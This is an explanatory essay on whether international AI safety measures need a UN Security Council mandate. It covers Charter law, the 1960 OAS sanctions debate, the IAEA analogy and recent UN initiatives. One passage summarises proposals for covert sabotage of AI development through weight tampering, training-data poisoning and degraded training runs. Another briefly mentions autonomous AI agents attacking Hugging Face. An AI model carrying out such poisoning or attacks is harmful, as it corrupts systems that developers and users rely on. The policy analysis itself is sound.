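# Do international AI safety measures need a central mandate, and how do regional blocs respond?

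## What a central mandate is and which AI safety measures need one

International AI safety measures are steps that governments take across borders to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. They include joint testing of models, inspections of data centres, limits on the sale of advanced chips, and rules about which AI products may enter a market. A few proposals even include sabotage or air strikes against a developer who refuses to stop. Governments disagree about who may authorise these measures. Some want a body under the United Nations to do it, and some insist that each state decides for itself. Others prefer to act through a coalition or a regional bloc. A coalition is a group of states that share an aim and do not wait for the consent of outsiders. A regional bloc is a standing organisation of states from one region, such as the European Union, the African Union or the Association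 of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

A central mandate is permission or instruction from one body that claims authority over all states. Much of the disagreement is about whether international AI safety measures need one. People usually have the United Nations Security Council in mind, because its decisions on peace and security bind nearly every government.

Suppose a company starts a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a new AI model. Several foreign governments conclude from the information they can get that the run is unsafe, perhaps because they doubt that the company will be able to control the model. The host state, where the chips are located, disagrees, or agrees but does nothing. Who may act, and on whose authority?

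Whether a safety measure needs a central mandate depends on what it involves. A government cannot send its police into a data centre in another country, but it can take many other actions without anyone's permission.

### The rules on consent and force

Nigel White, in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, describes traditional international law as a system in which states consent to obligations through treaty or custom and no higher authority imposes them. A treaty therefore binds only the states that join it. If thirty governments agree to cap the size of training runs, a thirty-first that stayed out may still run training of any size, and the thirty cannot bind it by voting among themselves.

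The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, follows the same principle, although it looks like an exception. Nearly every state has joined, and by joining, each accepted that a small council could later bind it against its wishes.

Under Article 2(4) of the Charter, members may not threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Most lawyers read "force" as military force, so the ban does not cover economic pressure, however severe. White places the ban among the peremptory norms of international law, which states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors writing on AI and sabotage in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, count three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or the state using force is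 defending itself.

Under Articles 24 and 25 of the UN Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree to carry out its decisions. Before the Council can impose anything, it must find under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Council has held several meetings on AI, but a debate is not such a finding and does not in itself oblige anyone to do anything. After a finding, Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as a trade embargo, the cutting of communications or the end of diplomatic relations, and Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces. The Council's orders go to states, so they would affect a company that trains models through the laws of its own country, or of the countries where it buys its chips and sells its products.

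The Council has fifteen members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. Because both countries hold a veto, the Council cannot order any action against a training run that either of them wants to protect, whether at home or on an ally's territory.

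Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, against an armed attack. It does not need the Security Council's approval first, but it must immediately report its actions to the Council, which can still step in.

*Chapter VIII* of the United Nations Charter sets rules for regional organisations. Article 52 allows them to deal with peace and security in their region as long as their activities are consistent with the UN's purposes, and Article 54 requires them to keep the Security Council informed. But Article 53 bars them from taking "enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation, a formal decision that makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful.

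The drafters did not define "enforcement action". If the phrase covers only armed force, a regional bloc can impose an embargo on a state that hosts a dangerous training run and need only inform the Council. If it also covers economic sanctions, the embargo needs nine Council votes and no veto.

### The dispute of 1960 over "enforcement action"

The Council faced this question in September 1960. Venezuela had accused the Dominican Republic, then ruled by the dictator Rafael Trujillo, of a plot against its government that culminated on 24 June in an attempt to kill the Venezuelan president, Rómulo Betancourt. In August the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional organisation of the Americas, met in San José and found the charge proved. They agreed that all members would break diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic and partly interrupt economic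 relations, beginning with the arms trade. The Dominican delegate objected that these measures would not be valid without the Security Council's approval. The ministers adopted them without seeking that approval and told the OAS secretary-general to inform the Council.

The Soviet Union then asked the Council to approve the sanctions. In the debate at the UN Security Council (1960), the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, Kuznetsov, called the OAS decision right and proper. He argued that the sanctions were enforcement action, that only the Council could authorise them, and that its approval would give them legal force. Argentina's delegate, Amadeo, pointed out that if the Council could approve the sanctions, it could also annul or revise them. Requiring Council approval would also have given each permanent member, including the Soviet Union, a veto over whatever the OAS decided next.

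Amadeo saw strong reasons to limit Article 53 to armed force but wanted to leave the question for a calmer time. Wadsworth, for the United States, rejected the Soviet reading. He argued that any sovereign state could take either of the two measures on its own, so the OAS only had to report them to the Council. Ecuador's delegate, Correa, went through the possible meanings of the article and found no firm answer in the Charter's drafting history or the Council's earlier decisions. He also made a suggestion that still seems sound, that a regional body might need authorisation only for acts that would otherwise break international law, such as the use of force, and not for acts that every state is free to perform, such as breaking diplomatic relations.

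Sir Claude Corea of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, gave the most careful speech on the other side at the UN Security Council's *894th Meeting* (1960). He argued that to enforce a measure simply means to implement it, so Article 53 covers the economic and diplomatic sanctions of Article 41 as well as the armed force of Article 42. He accepted that a state acting alone may cut its ties with anybody. But when it acts as a member of a regional organisation, he argued, its own rights may merge into the organisation's rights and duties under the Charter, and a joint embargo is then more than twenty separate ones. This is a serious reply to Wadsworth, but Corea deferred to the Latin American states because the matter was chiefly theirs, and supported the mild draft that Argentina, Ecuador and the United States had put forward.

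The draft became Security Council resolution 156 (1960), in which the Council "takes note" of the OAS report and of the measures against the Dominican Republic. Nine of the Council's then eleven members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The wording mattered because approving the sanctions would have conceded that they needed approval, while taking note of them did not. Corea read slightly more into the phrase, saying that a Council that notes a measure and does not object more or less concurs in it. At most, that makes the resolution an endorsement, which is political approval without the legal effect of an authorisation.

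So the Council left the legal question open, and lawyers still disagree about it. White says only that Article 53 "seems to provide" that non-forcible measures need the Council's authorisation if they amount to enforcement action, which leaves open whether they do. *The Law of Economic Sanctions* reports a group's conclusion that such sanctions are generally prohibited, with exceptions that include certain cases in which a regional organisation sanctions its own members. The Dominican Republic was a member of the OAS, but a state that hosts a frontier training run will usually not belong to the bloc that objects to it, so this exception would usually not apply.

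Some regional measures have gone further than that list. After civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, the European Union imposed sanctions on the country although the Council had adopted none. An article from the Académie de Géopolitique de Paris treats a Council finding of a threat to the peace as a precondition for sanctions against any state. The text gives little support for this. Article 39 sets a condition on the Council's own powers, and nothing in it prevents governments from stopping trade that they are otherwise free to stop. Correa's reading is probably the best available, because it explains the purpose of authorisation, which is to permit acts that would otherwise be unlawful. But if enforcement action means only acts that other rules already forbid, Article 53 adds little to Article 2(4), and Corea had reason to find such a reading too narrow.

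### From the host's order to an armed strike

Back to the training run. The measures open to the worried governments form a rough ladder, and the law changes as they climb.

The lowest-level measure is an order from the host state to stop. It needs no central mandate or consent from other states, since a government regulates what happens on its own territory. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, international law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, including nationality, which lets a government regulate a data centre abroad through the company that operates it. The US government can therefore give orders to an American operator, and those orders may contradict the host state's. Disputes at this level are usually about whose order prevails, and a central mandate has little bearing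 on them.

Inspection by foreigners is more intrusive and needs consent from the host, which may give it by treaty, through membership of an organisation, or case by case. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty in which this consent would be broad. Parties would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a run). They would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

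All of that would be lawful among the parties without Security Council approval, but it would not bind a state that declined to sign. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where those offers fail, by imposing economic sanctions. Consent given under such economic pressure is still legally valid, whereas a treaty procured by the threat or use of force is void. If the host still refuses, only a binding Council decision could oblige it to admit inspectors.

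A third possibility is to close foreign markets to the developer. This requires neither a mandate nor the host state's consent, because each government decides what people may sell on its own territory. The mildest version is a market-access condition, a rule that a product may be sold only if its maker meets stated requirements. Such a rule applies to every maker and singles out no state, so it is hard to call it enforcement action even on the Soviet reading of 1960. But an embargo by a whole bloc against the host state closely resembles the measures against Trujillo, so the 1960 disagreement over what counts as enforcement action fully applies to it.

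Closing a market may also breach the trade commitments that most governments have made at the World Trade Organization and in bilateral agreements. A government that closes its market then has to find an exception in the agreement, usually one for national security, or justify the breach as a countermeasure. White describes a countermeasure as a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that is excused because the other side committed an earlier wrong. It must be temporary, proportionate and free of force, and its purpose must be to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, not to punish.

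The standard example is a 1978 dispute over air services. France had stopped passengers of the American airline PanAm from disembarking in Paris after PanAm switched to a different type of aircraft in London. The United States prepared to bar some French flights in return. The arbitrators found that PanAm had acted within its treaty rights and that the American response was a permissible countermeasure.

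A countermeasure must respond to a breach of international law, and a state that hosts a reckless training run commits one only if it has signed a treaty on the subject or the run has already caused harm for which the state is responsible. Corn and Jensen take a similar view of China's AI research, which in most cases does not legally wrong anyone. A countermeasure can also come too late. In 2011 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected Greece's claim that blocking Macedonia's entry into NATO was a countermeasure, partly because the Macedonian breach that Greece complained of had ended four years before Greece acted. Governments that want to punish a training run after it has finished would face the same objection.

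Without a mandate, states can still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation, and most market closures can take that form. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, however, a member's duties to the UN prevail over its other treaties, so an embargo ordered by the Security Council would override any conflicting trade agreements. The Council could also order reluctant governments to join an embargo, whereas a coalition can only try to persuade them.

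Denying chips has the same legal basis. A government may stop goods from leaving its territory without a mandate or the host's permission. In 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, but found that it broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Customary law likewise leaves governments largely free to restrict chip exports, though particular treaties may limit that freedom.

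Lawyers disagree about how far this freedom extends. Controls are more contentious when a government applies them to goods that foreign firms make and sell abroad. Their purpose also matters. The customary rule against intervention forbids one state to coerce another in matters that are the other's to decide. Imposing a chip embargo and demanding that a country give up frontier AI altogether comes closer to breaking that rule than simply refusing to sell. White describes the area between countermeasures by states and sanctions by international organisations as grey, with regulation that is rudimentary or perhaps absent. His example is the embargo that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt imposed on Qatar in 2017. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and demanded, among other things, that it shut the Al-Jazeera television network. In White's view, self-declared victims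 were acting as judge, jury and executioner. A coalition that decides for itself which training runs are unsafe and then withholds chips should expect the same complaint.

Legal opinion varies most on covert sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on competition between states over advanced AI, describes some of the methods. Insiders could tamper with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data or the factories that make its chips, and hackers could quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper compares such attacks to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, and treats the prospect of them as a system of deterrence between rivals. Saboteurs will not ask the host state for consent, so whether they need a mandate depends on whether their actions amount to force.

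Corn and Jensen consider an American operation to poison the data on which China trains its AI. They think this would be unlikely to count as a use of force, in which case Article 2(4) would not apply and the Security Council would not be involved. The rule against intervention could still apply, depending on the result the saboteur intends. They argue that corrupting data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of some protected prerogative, may be coercion. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could avoid breaking either rule, but add that they are not recommending one.

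Other lawyers would rule out more kinds of sabotage. France is among the governments that think a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without force or coercion. The British government denies that any such separate rule exists. Even the threshold for force is uncertain. Many argue that Stuxnet crossed it, but Corn and Jensen know of no state that has made the claim, and a comment in The National (2026) still places cyberattacks by states in a legal grey area. An operation that destroyed a cooling plant and killed its workers would be much harder to distinguish from a bombing than one that corrupted a data set.

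An armed strike on the data centre, by contrast, is a use of force against the host state. A host willing to consent to the strike could cut off the power instead, so the attackers need a mandate from the Security Council unless they can claim self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack for such a claim. Many lawyers, including Corn and Jensen, would accept an imminent attack, but the two think it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI meets even that test. A training run may alarm neighbouring states without being an armed attack, and a government that bombed one would be relying on a very broad reading of self-defence.

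A coalition also cannot use a treaty to exempt itself from the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI projects and cites Article 51 of the Charter in support. If a project did amount to an armed attack, states would have the right of self-defence without the treaty. If it did not, a treaty among some states could not remove the protection that Article 2(4) gives to the others.

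In 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the buildings served military or civilian purposes, and scholars discussed whether a data centre becomes a lawful target once an army depends on it. That question is easily confused with whether Iran was entitled to attack the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at all. The first question falls under the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight. As the analysis at Just Security explains, it has no bearing on the second, which falls under the law on when states may use force. A government that wanted to bomb a training run would have to satisfy both bodies of law, and proving that the building was a military objective would satisfy only the law of armed conflict.

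Most AI safety measures that governments and researchers now propose need no central authorisation. These include national rules for developers, treaty inspections, conditions on market access and controls on chips. Inspections do need the host's consent, and a regional embargo still raises the question, disputed in 1960, of whether regional sanctions need authorisation. Force against an unwilling state needs authorisation unless self-defence applies. Whether sabotage needs it depends on the damage it does.

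### Legality, acceptance and enforceability

Showing that a measure is legal does not show that it is accepted or enforceable. A measure is legal if the rules permit it. It is accepted if governments and publics treat it as rightful, whatever lawyers conclude. It is enforceable if someone has the power to penalize a state or company that breaks it, through fines, closed markets, sanctions or force. People who call for a central mandate often want all three and speak as if a Security Council vote would provide them together.

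*To Condone or Condemn?* (2007), a law article on regional enforcement without the Security Council's permission, observes that major international actors insist the Charter rule has no exceptions but repeatedly tolerate breaches of it. It argues that two legal systems operate side by side, one in the text of the Charter and a vaguer one made of what states actually expect and demand. It is debatable whether the second counts as law, but states do behave this way, so a regional bloc planning an AI measure will want to know what other governments will tolerate as well as what Article 53 allows. Even if a refusal to sell chips is lawful, the countries that go without may regard it as an abuse.

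Enforceability is also a separate matter. The Council can bind almost every state in the world, but it has no customs officers or army of its own and depends on members to carry out its decisions. National governments have the same problem on a smaller scale. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that a state with a sound claim to jurisdiction over a data centre controls it only if it also has the power to enforce its orders, a company that cooperates, or suitable agreements with other states.

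The legality of the 1960 sanctions stayed in dispute, but their acceptance was almost complete, since no member of the Council defended Trujillo's conduct or voted against the resolution. Correa told the Council that the members of the OAS had already enforced almost everything they had agreed. Kuznetsov promised that the Council's approval would make the sanctions lawful and more effective, but it is hard to see how it would have made them more effective, since his draft asked no state outside the Americas to join them.

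## The case for an authority under the United Nations

Most AI safety measures are lawful without the Security Council's permission, so supporters of a UN authority have to give other reasons for it. They argue that a world body would be fairer to countries with no frontier developers, that rival powers would trust its inspectors more than each other's, and that companies could not escape its rules by moving. Most supporters want a body that sets standards and checks whether developers meet them, and they leave open whether it could ever forbid a training run. Few ask for a central mandate in the strict sense.

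### What Guterres, China and twenty governments want

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in December 2024 that every moment of delay in setting up international guardrails raised the risk for everyone, UN Geneva (2024) reported. He made a more specific request at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He asked member states to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

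He took the same message to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also said companies should answer for their products as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He called the issue "a question of power", and said that most states had had little say in technologies that would shape their futures.

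As Xinhua reports it, the proposal would not give the Council or anyone else the power to license a model or stop a training run. The only legally binding instrument Guterres called for in the speech concerned lethal autonomous weapons. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he had also said in Bridgetown that countries could strengthen their national approaches without a one-size-fits-all model. He wanted them to coordinate by using comparable assessments and common terms, and by sharing what they learned from serious incidents.

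China also wants the UN at the centre. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and the Shanghai Declaration, issued at China's AI conference in July 2024, backed the UN as the "main channel". This position suits China because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where each member has one, and China can veto resolutions in the Security Council. That doesn't make the position insincere, but neither document offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing has also promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

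The broadest recent appeal came from a group of mostly middle-sized powers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a two-page statement on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. They had put it together quickly. Støre said the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, texted his agreement within ten minutes, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

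The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
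- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call's last request uses the verb "explore". As the Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the Call is not binding and does not create an agency, thresholds or a testing regime. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing but does not specify who would require it. The newspaper places the possible institution under the UN framework, but the text only addresses UN member states and does not specify where the institution would sit.

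Stubb said he preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it was tied to the UN. DCNews, a Romanian outlet relaying an interview with Politico, takes this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped that two groups of large economies, the G7 and the G20 under its coming British presidency, would take up the subject because they were more focused than the UN. The Call's two initiators are therefore less attached to the UN than Guterres is. They want an institution, but would accept one outside the UN if that brought in the United States.

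Twenty-two people signed at the start, from twenty countries and the European Commission:

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Støre (Norway); Stubb and Prime Minister Orpo (Finland); Frederiksen (Denmark); Frostadóttir (Iceland); Michal (Estonia); Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
| Rest of Europe | Merz (Germany); Martin (Ireland); Jetten (Netherlands); Sánchez (Spain); Sandu (Moldova); von der Leyen (President of the European Commission) |
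| Middle East and Central Asia | Al Zayani (Bahrain); Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates); Fidan (Türkiye); Tokayev (Kazakhstan) |
| Africa | Ruto (Kenya); Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Albanese (Australia); Wong (Singapore); Carney (Canada) |

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent from the first signatories, and DCNews adds Italy and Poland. Russia was also absent, so none of the first signatories held a veto in the Security Council. That week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to reporter.gr.

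By late October more than thirty leaders had signed the Call. Accounts conflict on whether France is among them. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported in September that France had not signed. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which President Macron's office released on 9 November, names the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. This implies some endorsement but doesn't show whether France signed.

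### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states agreed to set them up in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly founded both in August 2025 by resolution 79/325, without a vote. But in February 2026 the Assembly did vote on appointing the panel's forty members, approving them by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. China and most of America's allies voted in favour.

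The panel's job is to review AI research and report on it to inform policy without prescribing any. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss that evidence and exchange ideas. Neither can authorise a measure, forbid a model, inspect a laboratory or oblige a company to hand over data. After the panel published its first thematic brief, Guterres invited outside experts, including people at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The panel depends on such voluntary help because the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them.

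The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found officials connected with it surprisingly frank about what it could achieve. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. He expected company policies and national rules with worldwide effects to take their place.

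Tony Oweke is more hopeful in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argues that the UN can at least broker agreements between countries on matters such as health, warfare and food security, and at most help enforceable law spread through treaties or the national strategies the UN influences. He says the Compact gave the UN "a clear mandate", but he means a mandate to found the panel and the Dialogue, and nobody has given the UN a mandate to govern AI companies.

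### Why one body, and why the UN

The simplest argument for a UN authority is that harm from AI crosses borders. Stubb and Støre cited the July 2026 attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Oweke gives less dramatic examples, such as cancer-detection systems that were trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnose people elsewhere, whose skin tones and disease profiles were missing from the data. The people misdiagnosed have no power over the developer.

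Cross-border harm is a good reason for governments to cooperate, but a weaker reason for them to obey a single authority. The signatories of the Paris Call write that no state, company or "international organization" can manage all these risks alone, which counts against a world regulator as much as against national ones. Governments have also dealt with a global harm through a treaty they joined by consent, without waiting for the Security Council. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls that treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

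The argument about voice seems stronger. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined membership of the seven most important international initiatives on AI. Chesterman, its principal researcher, reports that only the G7 members belonged to all seven and that a hundred other states belonged to none. If those states must live with rules on testing, chips or market access, they have a fair claim to help write them, and the UN is the only organisation where nearly all of them already have a seat. They may also be more willing to follow rules they helped write.

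But the UN General Assembly, where all states vote, can only recommend, and most states have no seat on the Security Council, which can bind them. A Kenyan minister who objects to rules made in Washington or Brussels would gain little from Council decisions, which Washington can veto. Governments would need a new treaty to combine wide participation with binding rules, and Washington could decline to join it.

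Including governments also does not mean that everyone they govern is represented. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which is separate from the scientific panel, opened in July with more than forty members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that it had no members from civil society or academia, and that an open letter protested their absence.

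Some advocates argue that rival states need inspectors they can both trust. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, for example, each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying in its data centres. An international inspectorate with staff from many countries and published methods could give both governments findings that neither had written. This is probably the best argument for a central body, because rivals cannot easily do this work for each other.

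An international label does not by itself make a verifier neutral. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it describes as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a worldwide testing system, and remarks that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. A government that distrusts China will not trust a Chinese-led test just because it carries a UN agency's name. Inspectors with deep access to a model could also leak its secrets, so developers would want a say in choosing them.

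One set of rules would also make it harder for companies and governments to choose whichever rules or institutions suit them. A company can move its work to a permissive country (regulatory arbitrage), and a government can take its business to the international body it prefers (forum shopping). Oweke describes how much national rules already differ. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, India on non-binding guidelines, and Brazil's legislature is considering a law that sorts AI systems by risk. Rules that bound every country would leave companies no permissive country to move to. However, the UN's current bodies cannot bind any country, and a voluntary world standard would let permissive countries stay permissive.

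### The scholarly debate on centralisation

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed these considerations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of other international regimes. They saw two advantages in a central body. It would have more political weight than many small ones, and it would be more efficient, because states would not have to follow the same subject through dozens of meetings. This efficiency matters most to poor countries, which cannot afford to send delegates to all of them.

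One argument against a central body is that governments take years to found one, and it may then be unable to change as quickly as the technology does. For example, if a treaty caps the computing operations allowed in a training run and developers then learn to build equally capable models with fewer, the agency will be enforcing a cap that is too high until all its members agree to lower it. Another risk is capture, since a company or a great power that wants weak rules has only one institution to win over.

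The three also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, since strict rules drive states away and rules that everyone will sign tend to be weak. This trade-off is sharpest for a UN body, which aims for the greatest possible breadth. They think forum shopping can help as well as harm, because weaker states sometimes benefit from having another institution to turn to when the main one ignores them. They conclude that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

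They wrote before ChatGPT and before the UN had either of its AI bodies, but events have mostly borne out their worries. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, with functions from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Governments had taken up very few. According to Chesterman, when member states discussed the matter concretely at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The resulting panel and Dialogue are cheap, broad and shallow, much as one would expect from the trade-off.

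Maas returned to the question in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025). By Chesterman's account, Maas declines to offer a blueprint. He studies AI governance as a regime complex, a set of institutions whose mandates overlap and affect one another. He sees some advantages in this arrangement, since separate bodies can try different rules and learn from each other, and they suit a world in which states disagree about a great deal. He is more tolerant of fragmentation than the advocates of a UN authority are.

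Chesterman finds Maas's account too hopeful because it refers to what "we" should do more than 400 times without explaining why the people who hold power would do it. He is not arguing that a central body would do better. Private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, such as what to build, how fast, and when to release it. The UN deals with this awkwardly. In the Global Digital Compact, states commit to bring their digital laws into line with international law, but only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

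Natorski puts more weight on governments, arguing that states still make the final decisions in multilateral talks on AI even when companies take part. The two accounts are compatible. States decide what a UN text says, but companies decide which models to build, so the text affects the models only if a government enforces it on the companies. Chesterman himself cites American controls on chip exports as proof that a state can do this. Advocates of a UN authority therefore need the governments with power over the developers, above all the American and Chinese ones, to lend that power to the institution, because a better design would not supply it.

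Matthias Spielkamp, of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, wants faster action. In a cash.ch report, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that they need no new institution for that. But his remedy does less for countries that host no developers and have no large market they could close to AI companies, and these countries have the strongest case for a UN body.

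### What an agency like the IAEA could do

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the institution he envisioned to the IAEA. The IAEA is the most popular model among governments, and Chesterman proposed a similar agency for AI in 2021. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how much a respected international inspectorate can achieve without any power to command.

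The IAEA, which began work in 1957, has its own statute, members and board. An agreement links it to the UN, so it is part of the wider UN system but not a UN organ. An AI agency built the same way might at least partly address Stubb's worry about the UN's umbrella.

Its inspectors enter a country because the country has agreed to let them in. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to accept inspection. Each one signs an agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the material, check cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the declaration. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme that these checks had missed. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at shorter notice, but only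 in states that accept it. (European states had a regional inspectorate of their own, Euratom, with which the IAEA had to come to terms.)

When the agency's board finds a breach, it can demand a remedy, cut off technical help and suspend a member's privileges. It cannot impose a trade embargo or use force. The agency's statute requires the board to report the breach to the Security Council, which decides how to respond. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council adopted no measures. North Korea, which the board had reported in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

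An AI agency with the same powers could count chips in its members' data centres, test models by agreed methods and warn governments when a developer crossed a threshold. The Call lists these functions, and they would provide much of the independent oversight that Guterres wants. If a host state refused the agency access to the training run described earlier, the agency could report the refusal to the Council but could not stop the run. An IAEA for AI would therefore provide verification, and perhaps evidence for a central mandate later, but it would not provide the mandate itself.

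Copying the nuclear bargain would also let the leading AI countries choose which sites to open to inspection, which would be fatal to an AI agency. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Inspection falls most heavily on countries without nuclear weapons. On the same terms, an AI agency would inspect Kenya and Norway thoroughly but enter American and Chinese laboratories only by invitation. Advocates of a UN authority need it to inspect the leading countries most closely, but no inspectorate has ever obtained that access from the great powers without their consent.

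Inspectors also need something to measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its checks aim to detect the loss of that much. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent quantity for AI. The nearest candidate is computing power, because inspectors can count chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap and monitor it. Finished models are harder to track because they are files that someone can copy to another country in an afternoon.

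The IAEA attracted members partly by promising them help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the Bridgetown summit moved towards a similar exchange. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said there that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, Xinhua reports, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to build up countries' AI capacity. Generous offers of this kind would give many governments a reason to accept inspectors, but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have the processors.

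## The case for national control and deals between the great powers

The United States would probably refuse a UN authority over AI, however well designed. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. President Trump had told the General Assembly the same thing the day before. Both men spoke of "superintelligence", which usually means a machine far cleverer than people, but the Trump administration now uses the word for AI in general.

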